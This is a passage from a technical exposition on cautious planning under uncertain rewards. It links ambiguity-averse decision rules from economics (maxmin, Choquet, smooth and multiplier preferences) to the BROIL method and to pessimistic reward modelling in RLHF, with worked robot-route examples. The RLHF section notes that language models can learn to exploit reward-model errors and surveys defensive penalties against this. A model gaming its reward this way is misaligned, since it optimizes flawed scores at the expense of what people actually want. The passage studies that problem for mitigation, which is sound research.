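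Dividing by the best available return also removes the scale. Computer scientists call the result the competitive ratio, and *Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2000) analyses it alongside the worst-case and minimax regret rules. In the running example, the ratios are 1 and 0 for A, 0 and 1 for B, and 0.3 and 0.375 for C, so the best mixture takes A and B half the time each, whatever the scale of H2. But adding a constant to every return changes the ratios. With 10 added under H2, A's ratio there rises from 0 to 0.56, and a robot that can't randomize switches from waiting to A. Ratios also make no sense when the best return is zero or negative, as it is when every path incurs a net penalty.

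Setting the worst policy at 0 and the best at 1 under every candidate removes the dependence on each candidate's zero point and scale. It also gives every candidate equal stakes, so a candidate under which all routes are nearly equally good has as much influence as one under which a wrong turn destroys the robot.

The standard gamble, a method from decision analysis, keeps the difference in stakes. A person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery over two others, and Regan and Boutilier note that their questions can take this form. Suppose the designer sets staying at the dock at 0 and delivering a parcel at 1 under every candidate. If Alice would accept a 2% risk of lava to deliver the parcel, but no more, then lava is worth −49 on that scale, because 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−49) = 0. Watching a robot or a person cross safe ground could not reveal that number. The method assumes that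 each anchor is worth the same under every candidate, which would be a poor assumption if the designer mainly doubted whether the parcel mattered at all.

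## Ambiguity-averse rules that take the worst case over a set of beliefs

A cautious planner has to decide how much to trust the probabilities of the candidate rewards, even when those rewards share a zero and a scale. Economists' rules for ambiguity let the probabilities vary within a set. BROIL follows a rule of this kind, although it starts from a single posterior.

### Maxmin expected utility

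*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a two-urn version of Ellsberg's problem. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. A person who correctly guesses the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. As with Ellsberg's one-urn problem, no single probability distribution explains these choices.

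Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the person has too little information to settle on one probability, and therefore considers a set of them and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the probability of each colour in urn B ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet on either colour scores 0.3 of the prize's utility, while a bet on urn A scores 0.5.

The general rule has three ingredients. A state describes everything relevant that the person doesn't know. An act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state. The set C contains probability distributions over the states, called priors, and includes every average of its members. The score of an act f is then

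J(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) u(f(s)), with the sum over all states s,

where u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f gives in state s. In reward learning, the states are the candidate rewards, the acts are policies, and u(f(s)) is a policy's return under one candidate. Ordinary expected utility is the case where C contains a single distribution.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also prove that a person's preferences fit this rule exactly when they satisfy five conditions. Three of these are that the person ranks all acts consistently, that the ranking has no sudden jumps, and that an act at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. The other two replace the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that anyone who prefers f to g also prefers a mixture of f with any third act h to the same mixture of g with h. Certainty-independence requires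 this only when h is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state. Uncertainty aversion requires that a mixture of two equally good acts be at least as good as either.

The running example shows why the full axiom is too strong for a cautious planner. If the robot allows every belief about H1 and H2, routes A and B both score 0. Waiting is a constant act, worth 3 under either candidate. An even mixture of A and waiting returns 6.5 under H1 and 1.5 under H2, and an even mixture of B and waiting returns 1.5 and 5.5, so both mixtures score 1.5. Mixing each route evenly with B instead breaks the tie. A mixed with B returns 5 and 4 and scores 4, while B mixed with itself still scores 0. Mixing in B raises A's worst case this much because B returns 8 under H2, where A returns 0. Waiting adds the same amount under both candidates, so it can't even out A's returns in this way.

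The mixtures in these axioms happen within each state, so the coin's odds apply whichever candidate reward function is true. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) distinguishes these mixtures from a coin tossed before the state is settled, which it treats as no hedge.

Unless the person is indifferent between all acts, their choices determine the set C uniquely, but they don't show why it is that size. Someone who knows nothing about urn B may still act on the range from 0.3 to 0.7 because that is as cautious as they want to be. Akita and Nakamura note that a larger set can mean stronger aversion to ambiguity, but it can also reflect poorer information.

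### Wald's rule and Choquet expected utility

The statistician Abraham Wald recommended worst-case reasoning in 1950 for experimenters who have no prior distribution or don't know it. His rule follows from maxmin expected utility if C contains every distribution over the states. Write vᵢ for a policy's return under candidate i. The belief that gives the lowest average puts all its weight on the worst candidate, so

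min over all q of Σ qᵢ vᵢ = min over i of vᵢ.

Inverse reward design with one minimum for the whole trip is therefore maxmin expected utility with every belief over the sampled rewards allowed. The per-step minimum also lets the belief change at every step, so the plan "A, then B" scores 0. Measuring returns against a baseline changes the numbers vᵢ but not the set of beliefs.

Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler developed a few years earlier, drops the requirement that probabilities add up. Suppose the robot gives H1 a weight of 0.3 and H2 a weight of 0.2, and leaves the other 0.5 unassigned. To score a policy, it starts with the lowest return, which is guaranteed. It then adds each step up to the next-higher return, multiplied by the weight of the set of candidates under which the policy earns at least that higher return. Route A scores 0 + 10 × 0.3 = 3, and route B scores 0 + 8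 × 0.2 = 1.6. The even mixture of A and B, which returns 5 under H1 and 4 under H2, scores 4 + 1 × 0.3 = 4.3.

A maxmin planner would calculate the same scores if its beliefs gave H1 any probability from 0.3 to 0.8. The two rules agree in this way whenever the weights ν are convex, meaning that

ν(E ∪ F) + ν(E ∩ F) ≥ ν(E) + ν(F)

for any two sets of states E and F. The matching set C contains every distribution that gives each set of states at least its weight.

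Neither rule covers all cases of the other. Choquet expected utility can describe people who like ambiguity if the weights aren't convex, and some sets of beliefs don't correspond to any weights. Suppose a robot has three candidates and knows only that H2 is at least twice as probable as H3. The lowest probabilities consistent with this imply only that H3's probability is at most 1/3, so they also allow a belief that gives H3 a probability of 1/3 and H2 a probability of zero, which the robot knows to be wrong.

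### BROIL as a worst case over reweighted posteriors

BROIL's score adds λ times the average return to 1 − λ times CVaR. To write it as a worst case over beliefs, we start with a second definition of CVaR, equivalent to the one above. With pᵢ for the posterior probability of candidate i,

CVaR = min over m of Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where 0 ≤ mᵢ ≤ pᵢ / (1 − α) and Σ mᵢ = 1.

The average is lowest when the worst candidate gets as much weight as the limit permits, then the next worst, and so on until the weights sum to one. With a tail share of 0.05, each candidate's weight can be at most 20 times its posterior probability, so the worst 5% of the posterior receives all the weight. For route A with a tail share of 0.5, H2 can receive at most 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The remaining 0.2 goes to H1, so the average is 0.2 × 10 = 2, as before.

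Reinforcement-learning researchers use this definition to prepare agents for errors in a simulator. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) aims to train an agent on its worst runs, which are hard to sample directly. Its method steers a generative model towards runs with low reward and tries to keep the reweighting within CVaR's limits. The resulting agents outperformed those trained with earlier methods on standard simulated-robot tasks after the physics had changed. This method reweights possible runs under a known reward, whereas BROIL reweights candidate rewards. In both, the limit on reweighting applies to the whole run, not to each step.

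We can now add the average return. The average doesn't depend on m, so it can move inside the minimum:

λ Σ pᵢ vᵢ + (1 − λ) min over m of Σ mᵢ vᵢ

= min over m of Σ (λ pᵢ + (1 − λ) mᵢ) vᵢ.

Define qᵢ = λ pᵢ + (1 − λ) mᵢ. These numbers are non-negative and sum to one, so q is itself a belief about the candidates. Since mᵢ lies between 0 and pᵢ / (1 − α), the new belief satisfies

λ pᵢ ≤ qᵢ ≤ (λ + (1 − λ) / (1 − α)) pᵢ.

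Conversely, if λ is below 1, any belief q within these limits comes from the permitted weights mᵢ = (qᵢ − λ pᵢ) / (1 − λ). BROIL's score is therefore exactly the lowest average return over all beliefs within the limits, which means BROIL applies maxmin expected utility to a set of reweighted posteriors. This set contains only the posterior when λ = 1, and every belief over the candidates when λ = 0 and the tail share is small enough.

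PG-BROIL's learning rule weights candidates outside and inside the tail by the multipliers in these limits. Each training step therefore improves the policy's average return under its current worst belief, except when the rule makes errors with highly probable candidates.

In the running example, the posterior is 0.6 for H1 and 0.4 for H2. The table gives the limits for a cautious setting and a milder one. With only two candidates, the lower limit on one also restricts how high the other can go.

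| | λ = 0.5, α = 0.95 | λ = 0.8, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers on the posterior | 0.5 to 10.5 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Probability of H1 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Probability of H2 | 0.20 to 0.70 | 0.32 to 0.48 |
| Score of route A | 10 × 0.30 = 3 | 10 × 0.52 = 5.2 |
| Score of route B | 8 × 0.20 = 1.6 | 8 × 0.32 = 2.56 |
| Score of waiting | 3 | 3 |

The limits explain why the robot's plan jumped at λ = 0.74 in the earlier calculation. Route A is better than B on average when the probability of H1 is above 4/9. With α = 0.95, the lowest allowed probability of H1 is 0.6λ, which reaches 4/9 at λ = 0.74. At the milder setting, every allowed probability is above 4/9, so the robot always takes A. At the cautious setting, A is better under some allowed beliefs and B is better under others, and the robot does best by mixing the routes.

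BROIL is also an example of both maxmin and Choquet expected utility. The weight of a set of candidates is the lowest probability that any allowed belief gives it. If the set has posterior probability x and the upper multiplier is k, its weight is the larger of λx and 1 − k(1 − x). The cautious setting gives weights of 0.3 for H1 and 0.2 for H2, the same weights as in the Choquet example above.

### The Hodges–Lehmann rule

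If every candidate is at least as probable as the tail share, CVaR equals the lowest return and BROIL's score becomes

λ · mean + (1 − λ) · minimum.

The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed combining the expected value with the worst case in 1952, for people who have some confidence in a prior distribution but don't fully trust it. This is equivalent to taking the worst case over all beliefs of the form q = λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is the posterior, λ is the weight placed on it, and m can be any distribution. Statisticians call this set of beliefs an ε-contamination set, with ε = 1 − λ.

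Ellsberg used a variant of this rule to explain the choices in his experiments. He combined the expected payoff under a best estimate with the lowest expected payoff over the distributions a person considers reasonable. In the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls, suppose the best estimate for each colour is 1/3 and λ is 0.5. A bet on red scores 1/3, while a bet on black scores 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1/6. A bet on "black or yellow" scores 2/3, while a bet on "red or yellow" scores 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/2. The rule therefore predicts both common preferences.

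BROIL and the Hodges–Lehmann rule differ most when a terrible candidate is very improbable. Suppose that lava is worth −1,000 under a candidate with posterior probability 0.001 and 0 under the others. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, BROIL raises the probability of that candidate to at most 0.0105, so crossing lava scores −10.5. The Hodges–Lehmann rule can raise it to 0.5005, for a score of −500.5. BROIL's limit keeps very improbable candidates from dominating the plan, but it also means BROIL can correct an underestimated probability only up to a factor of 10.5.

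### Compound risk or ambiguity

An economist may object that BROIL's caution isn't aversion to ambiguity. Suppose a designer spins a wheel that selects H1 with probability 0.6 and H2 with probability 0.4, then tells the robot these probabilities but not the result. There is no ambiguity, because the robot knows the probabilities, yet at the cautious setting BROIL still gives route A a score of 3. If the reward were known and slippery ground meant that route A earned a reward of 10 with probability 0.6, the score would be 6.

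BROIL thus treats a 40% chance of getting nothing differently depending on whether it comes from uncertainty about the reward or from randomness in the world. Economists call this aversion to compound risk, meaning that someone dislikes a two-stage lottery more than a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. Many economists regard it as a mistake in reasoning but are more willing to accept ambiguity aversion as reasonable. Brown and colleagues describe BROIL in terms of risk and suggest separate statistical techniques for cases where the prior may be wrong, which supports interpreting BROIL as averse to compound risk.

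But a reward posterior, unlike the odds on a wheel, depends on doubtful assumptions. In the two-path case, the posterior of 0.6 assumed even prior odds and β = 1. If the prior probability of H1 could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and β could be any positive number, the posterior could be almost anywhere from 0.30 to 0.82. BROIL's range at the cautious setting is 0.30 to 0.80, so a planner that took the worst case over these assumptions would behave much like BROIL. Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, gives a similar reason for using risk measures in general, because many of them allow for any chosen distribution being an imperfect model.

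The close match in this example is partly a coincidence, because the two ranges respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the person takes the left path ten times and β is known to be 1. The observations multiply the odds of H1 by about 58, so priors from 0.3 to 0.7 give posteriors from 0.96 to 0.99. BROIL starts from the posterior for even odds, 0.983, and allows anything from 0.82 to 0.99. Its multipliers don't depend on how much evidence supports the posterior, so it can be too cautious when the support is strong and not cautious enough when it is weak.

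Both readings lead to the same policy for given values of λ and α, but those values should be chosen differently under each. They are a matter of taste if BROIL expresses a dislike of compound risk, but if it protects against a posterior that may be wrong, the designer should try to estimate how wrong the posterior could be and set the two values accordingly. The second reading justifies the method better, but published uses of BROIL have not set λ and α this way.

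### Giving weight to the best case

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that also considers the best case. With a weight h between 0 and 1, the score of a policy is

h · lowest return + (1 − h) · highest return.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) points out that Hurwicz was mainly interested in the wider class of rules that depend only on the best and worst cases. The weights on those two cases could, for instance, vary with how good and bad they are. Under any such rule, a policy that returns 0, 10, 10 and 10 under four candidate reward functions scores the same as one that returns 0, 0, 0 and 10. Economists usually apply the idea to a set of beliefs, giving weight h to the lowest expected utility over the set and 1 − h to the highest. They call this α-maxmin, and their α is the h used here, not BROIL's α.

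In the running example with every belief allowed, route A scores 10(1 − h), route B scores 8(1 − h), and waiting scores 3. A robot that can't randomize takes A if h is below 0.7 and otherwise waits. A robot that can randomize takes A if h is below 5/9, and above that it takes A with probability 4/9 and B otherwise, as the worst-case planner does. If we restrict the beliefs to the range of the cautious BROIL setting, the robot that can randomize switches from A to the mixture at h = 0.71 instead of 5/9, because the worst belief is less extreme.

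Giving weight to the best case can be dangerous in unfamiliar terrain. Suppose crossing lava is worth −50 under one candidate reward function and +100 under another, and the safe path is worth 0. With a weight of h = 0.6 on the worst case, the lava path scores 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 100 = 10, so the robot enters the lava even though it weights the worst case more heavily. A wide posterior can therefore lead a planner that uses the Hurwicz rule into lava that a worst-case planner would avoid.

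### Plans that change after learning

Rules that use a set of beliefs have problems when the agent learns something partway through. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow. Suppose a person considers any probability of red from 1/4 to 5/12 possible. The person will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow and, if it isn't, may bet on black or red. A yellow ball pays 1 whichever color the person plans to bet on.

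Before the draw, planning to bet on red guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, since red and yellow together make up two thirds of the balls. Planning to bet on black could give a chance as low as 7/12, so the person plans to bet on red. Then the person learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every belief by Bayes' rule. Black now has a probability between 4/9 (0.44) and 4/7, and red between 3/7 (0.43) and 5/9. Black has the higher minimum, so the person switches to black. The preference changes because the payment on yellow had offset the uncertainty about red, and yellow is now impossible.

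BROIL has the same problem if the agent learns about its reward and then plans again. Suppose that route B in the running example is closed, λ = 0.4 and α = 0.95. Suppose also that there is a third candidate, H3, with probability 0.1, under which the robot's return is −20 whatever it does. H1 and H2 keep their old proportions, with probabilities of 0.54 and 0.36. The robot will learn whether H3 is true before it sets off.

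The choice between route A and waiting matters only if H3 is false. But when the robot plans in advance, the tail consists entirely of H3, so both plans have a CVaR of −20 and their averages determine which scores higher. Route A scores 0.4 × 3.4 − 12 = −10.64 and waiting scores 0.4 × 0.7 − 12 = −11.72, so the robot plans to take route A. Once it learns that H3 is false, the posterior returns to 0.6 and 0.4, and the tail consists entirely of H2. Route A now scores 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and waiting scores 3, so the robot waits. If it had foreseen this, it would have given up one unit of return under every candidate to commit to route A.

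A planner that averages over the posterior never reverses a plan this way. Worst-case planning doesn't strictly reverse one here either, because both plans score −20 at the start and the robot is indifferent between them. BROIL assumes no further learning, so it doesn't have to address reversals, but methods that query a designer and then plan again do.

One remedy is to enlarge the set of beliefs until it is rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of an allowed belief about what the agent will learn next and an allowed belief about what follows, even when the two come from different members of the set. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, prove that, given the other conditions of their model, plans stay consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and the agent updates each belief in it by Bayes' rule.

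BROIL's set isn't rectangular in this example. It allows a probability of 0.64 for H3 and a probability of 0.225 for H1 given that H3 is false, but not both together. If we add the missing combinations, route A scores −11.99 at the start and waiting still scores −11.72. The larger set makes the robot more cautious from the start, so it plans to wait and keeps to its plan.

Hanany and Klibanoff object that rules of this kind can't describe the usual Ellsberg choices in their urn. Once the person knows that the ball isn't yellow, the choice between black and red looks the same whether yellow would have paid 1 or nothing. Yet people typically prefer red if yellow also pays and black if it doesn't. Hanany and Klibanoff propose updating only some of the beliefs, selected according to the original plan and the available options. If yellow pays, the person keeps only beliefs that make red at least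 as probable as black after the news, and if it pays nothing, only those that make black at least as probable as red. When a third bet that pays 19/36 on either colour is added, no single set of updated beliefs works for both problems.

Under this approach, the robot would take route A after learning that H3 is false. A second robot that had the same evidence about H1 and H2 but had never considered H3 would wait. Epstein and Schneider rule this out with an axiom that allows only possibilities that are still open to affect a choice. A designer who wants the robot to keep its plans has to accept either the wider set of beliefs or behaviour that depends on possibilities the robot has already excluded.

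## Smooth and penalty-based rules in economics and in language-model training

BROIL scores a policy using only the beliefs within strict limits, so a belief just outside them has no effect, even though one just inside can determine the score. Economists have also developed rules without such a cutoff. One averages over all the beliefs a person considers, but gives bad results more weight than good ones. Another takes the worst case over every possible belief, after adding a penalty that grows with the belief's distance from a best guess. For one choice of formula, the two rules are the same, and this shared rule also appears in research on training language models.

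### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, consider a person who has several probability distributions in mind and a view of how plausible each one is. The person works out the expected utility of an act f under each distribution π, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages:

V(f) = Σ μ(π) φ(E_π[u(f)]), with the sum over all the distributions π,

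where μ(π) is the plausibility of π. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises, a loss under one distribution outweighs an equal gain under an equally plausible one, and the person is averse to ambiguity.

Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, illustrates this. Suppose a person thinks it equally plausible that the 60 are all black or all yellow, the prize has a utility of 1, and φ is the square root. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3 in both cases, so it scores √(1/3), or 0.58. A bet on black has the same average chance of winning, but its probability is 2/3 in one case and 0 in the other, so it scores only 0.41. "Black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" scores 0.79. The model therefore predicts both common preferences, for red over black and for "black or yellow" over "red or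 yellow".

The model uses μ to describe a person's information and φ to describe their attitude to ambiguity, whereas in maxmin expected utility a single set of beliefs reflects both. As φ becomes more and more concave, the model approaches maxmin expected utility over the distributions the person considers possible.

For an agent with a reward posterior, each candidate reward can take the place of a distribution π, and its posterior probability pᵢ takes the place of μ. The return vᵢ under candidate i already averages over chance in the world, so a policy's score is Σ pᵢ φ(vᵢ). The agent is then neutral towards randomness in the world, such as slippery ground, but averse to uncertainty about its reward. Klibanoff and colleagues defend this kind of asymmetry with the example of a manager who consults several experts. The manager may guess that a certain expert has a 20% chance of being the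 best informed, but has less reason to trust this figure than the odds of a lottery.

A designer could also apply φ one level higher, to uncertainty about the posterior. In the two-path case, β = 1 gave H1 a probability of 0.6 and β = 3 gave it about 0.66, so route A has an average return of 6 or 6.6. If φ is applied only to these two similar numbers, the robot is barely cautious, so the designer has to decide which uncertainty the robot should be averse to.

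Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give axioms for the smooth model in the special case where the person believes that enough data would reveal the true distribution. Learning rewards from behaviour doesn't fit that case, because some candidate rewards predict the same behaviour, so the agent can't distinguish them however much behaviour it sees.

### A worst case with a penalty

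Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed multiplier preferences in 2001 for decision-makers who have a best guess about the probabilities but don't fully trust it. Strzalecki (2007), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, analyses the rule. Applied to returns over a reward posterior p, it gives a policy the score

V = min over q of ( Σ qᵢ vᵢ + τ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ) ).

The second sum is the relative entropy of q with respect to p, also known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away. We can picture an opponent who chooses q to make the average return low but is penalized for moving q away from p. The parameter τ sets the strength of the penalty, so a high τ reflects trust in the posterior.

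This minimum has a simple formula. Define

Z = Σ pᵢ exp(−vᵢ/τ) and q*ᵢ = pᵢ exp(−vᵢ/τ) / Z.

The second definition rearranges to vᵢ = −τ log Z − τ log(q*ᵢ / pᵢ). Substituting this for vᵢ gives

Σ qᵢ vᵢ + τ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ) = −τ log Z + τ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / q*ᵢ).

The last sum is the relative entropy of q with respect to q*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q = q*. The opponent's best choice is therefore q*, and the score is

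V = −τ log Σ pᵢ exp(−vᵢ/τ).

Finance theorists call this expression the entropic risk measure. It ranks policies the same way as the smooth model with φ(v) = −exp(−v/τ), so an exponential average over candidates is equivalent to a worst case with a relative-entropy penalty. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that only a linear or exponential φ gives rankings that never change when every return rises by the same amount.

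Because the two rules coincide, choices alone may not reveal why someone is cautious. In Strzalecki's example, a person with utility −exp(−x) who fully trusts the probabilities makes the same choices as a person with utility x who doubts them, with τ = 1. Bets with known odds can distinguish the two motives. If someone would exchange a bet on an urn with known contents for $45, but a bet on an urn with unknown contents for $40, the $5 gap measures their distrust of their own probabilities and can be used to calculate τ.

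Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, generalize the penalty. Their variational preferences use the score

V = min over q of ( Σ qᵢ vᵢ + c(q) ),

where the cost c(q) can be almost any convex function whose lowest value is zero. Maxmin expected utility has a cost of zero inside its set of beliefs and an infinite cost outside, so BROIL belongs to this family too. In multiplier preferences the cost rises gradually.

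### The exponential rule in the running example

If the robot takes route A with probability p and route B otherwise, its returns are 10p and 8(1 − p). Maximizing V means minimizing

0.6 exp(−10p/τ) + 0.4 exp(−8(1 − p)/τ).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives 6 exp(−10p/τ) = 3.2 exp(−8(1 − p)/τ). Taking logarithms, 18p − 8 = τ log(6/3.2), which is about 0.63τ, so

p = (8 + 0.63τ) / 18.

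| τ | Probability of A | Return under H1 | Return under H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.44 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 16 or more | 1 | 10 | 0 |

With α = 0.95, BROIL chose only the first or the last of these policies and jumped between them at λ = 0.74. The exponential rule moves through all the policies in between, so a small change in τ changes the policy only slightly. If the robot can randomize, it never waits under either rule.

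The exponential rule also avoids the reversal that BROIL showed when the robot learned that H3 was false. Its ranking depends on a sum with one term for each candidate. Route A and waiting have the same return under H3, so their H3 terms are equal, and removing those terms doesn't change which option scores higher. The rule avoids such reversals whenever the evidence only rules candidates out, but noisier evidence can still cause them.

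But τ is harder to set than λ or α, because it is measured in units of return. If every return is ten times larger, τ must be ten times larger to give the same policy, and demonstrations alone don't determine that scale. The rule still depends on each candidate's zero point. Adding k to every return under one candidate has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying its posterior weight by exp(−k/τ). With τ = 5, adding 10 to every return under H1 lowers the probability of route A from 0.62 to 0.06.

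The exponential rule also sets no fixed limit on how far the worst belief can move from the posterior. BROIL scored the earlier lava crossing, a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.001, at −10.5. The exponential rule scores it at −1.7 with τ = 1,000 but −314 with τ = 100, so a designer who worries about rare disasters has to choose τ very carefully.

### The entropic version of PG-BROIL

CVaR and the entropic risk measure are closely related mathematically. Both are examples of optimized certainty equivalents, which Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, write in the form

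max over σ of ( σ + E[g(X − σ)] ).

For CVaR, g(y) is y/(1 − α) when y is negative and 0 otherwise, so it has a sharp bend at zero. The smooth function g(y) = τ(1 − exp(−y/τ)) gives the entropic risk measure instead.

In the entropic version of PG-BROIL that Javed and colleagues tested, the multiplier on candidate i becomes

λ + (1 − λ) exp(−vᵢ/τ) / Z.

Under a smooth rule, the multiplier on each candidate reward function changes gradually as the policy improves. Unlike the CVaR multipliers, these multipliers always average one over the posterior, so the formula stays accurate when a few candidates have large probabilities.

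On CartPole, the trade-off and stability were similar to those with CVaR. In pointmass navigation, the vehicle crossed the edge of the gray region at λ = 0 and 0.2, whereas with CVaR it stayed out entirely at those values. TrashBot collected the most trash at λ = 0.7, compared with 0.8 for CVaR. The smoother weights brought no clear benefit in these tests. The value of τ was 1,000 for CartPole and 1 for TrashBot, so the appropriate setting can vary widely between tasks.

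### An effective reward for language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, and the language model can learn to exploit them. To limit this, the usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

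average of r(x, y) − β · (relative entropy of π with respect to π₀),

where x is a prompt, y a response and r the reward model's score. (This β is the weight on the penalty and has nothing to do with a demonstrator's reliability.) The policy that maximizes the objective is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a probability distribution over scores for each response. They then ask which single number should take the place of r in the objective. They imagine an opponent who can shift the distribution towards lower scores but pays β times the relative entropy for doing so. This is the problem solved above, with the scores of one response in place of the returns of a policy, so the effective reward is

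r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If r has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

Hahami and colleagues use this to connect three existing rules for an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models. As β grows, the opponent's penalty becomes prohibitive and r̃ approaches the ensemble's mean score. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the lowest score. The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, and it equals r̃ exactly if the scores are normally distributed and the multiple is 1/(2β). Developers had previously tuned that multiple by hand.

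The derivation doesn't determine how cautious to be, though. The penalty for shifting the scores and the penalty for moving away from the starting model are separate choices, and Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity. They also derive a formula with the opposite sign, β log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument with no opponent, and this formula gives a bonus to responses whose reward is uncertain. The caution therefore comes from assuming an opponent, not from uncertainty alone.

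The variance penalty can also be far too pessimistic when the distribution isn't normal. Route A has a mean of 6 and a variance of 24, so with β = 1 the normal formula gives it a score of 6 − 12 = −6, even though its lowest possible return is 0. An option that returned 0 under both candidates would score higher than route A, although route A is at least as good under both.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to outliers and on average overstates r̃. But the variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five reward models. The training data also make it harder for a reward model to learn how uncertain it should be, because they usually record only which response won. A response that 51% of people prefer can then get the same label as one that 99% prefer.

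### A penalty on each response doesn't produce hedging

The effective reward scores each response separately, before averaging over the model's possible responses. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy would always give the response with the highest r̃. In the running example, if the robot applies the exponential score to each option, it chooses route A when τ is above about 3.6 and waits when τ is lower. It has no reason to mix A and B, because the separate scores don't reflect that one route does well where the other does badly.

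At τ = 5, route A alone scores 3.7. The mixture that takes A with probability 0.62 scores 4.7 if the rule is applied to the whole policy, a gain that scoring each route separately does not show.

A trained language model still gives varied responses because the penalty keeps it near its starting model. Suppose the starting model chooses each of the three options with probability 1/3, and both penalty weights are 5. After training, it chooses A with probability 0.39, B with 0.27 and waiting with 0.34, whereas the hedging policy never waits. If we keep the cautious scores but remove the penalty for leaving the starting model, the trained policy always takes A.

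### Experiments with pessimistic reward models

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) build caution into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, takes an ordinary reward model and trains it further. At each step, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, and the reward model is used to select the one it scores highest. PET then lowers the scores of these selected responses relative to responses from a reference policy, while a second term in the objective keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons. This resembles a variational preference in which the penalty on a reward function is how badly it fits the data.

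On a standard dataset of posts to summarize, the summaries that an ordinary reward model scored highest won 32.0% of comparisons with human-written ones. After PET, this rose to 39.2%, though the human summaries still won most comparisons. A language model trained on the pessimistic reward, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, performed about as well as or better than models trained with several established methods. This suggests that such a penalty can be needlessly restrictive when the reward model is pessimistic enough. However, the method's theoretical guarantee covers only comparisons with policies whose responses are well represented in the data.

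Training a policy on a fixed pessimistic reward also differs from finding a cautious policy. In the running example, the worst belief for the best mixture gives H1 a probability of 4/9 whenever τ is below about 16. Under that belief, A and B both have a mean reward of 4.44. Training a robot on this mean reward therefore doesn't favor the mixture over always taking A, even though always taking A returns zero under one of the candidates and the mixture doesn't.

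Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize unfamiliar responses instead of disagreement between reward models. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, and the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward. They tested it on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a scoring rule selects one. The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the small network saw only responses to training problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The other two test sets contain harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best N and then at N = 512:

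| Scoring rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Familiarity only | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline that came from searching through more responses. Outside GSM8K, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combined rule still lost 7.5 points as the number of responses rose from its best value to 512. So the penalty can reduce the harm from a poor reward model, but it doesn't make that reward model informative.

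### Errors that every reward model shares

A penalty based on disagreement can't detect a mistake that all the reward models make. Suppose every model in an ensemble overrates long answers by the same amount. Their scores for a long answer agree, so the variance is zero, and the mean, the minimum and the exponential score are all too high by that amount.

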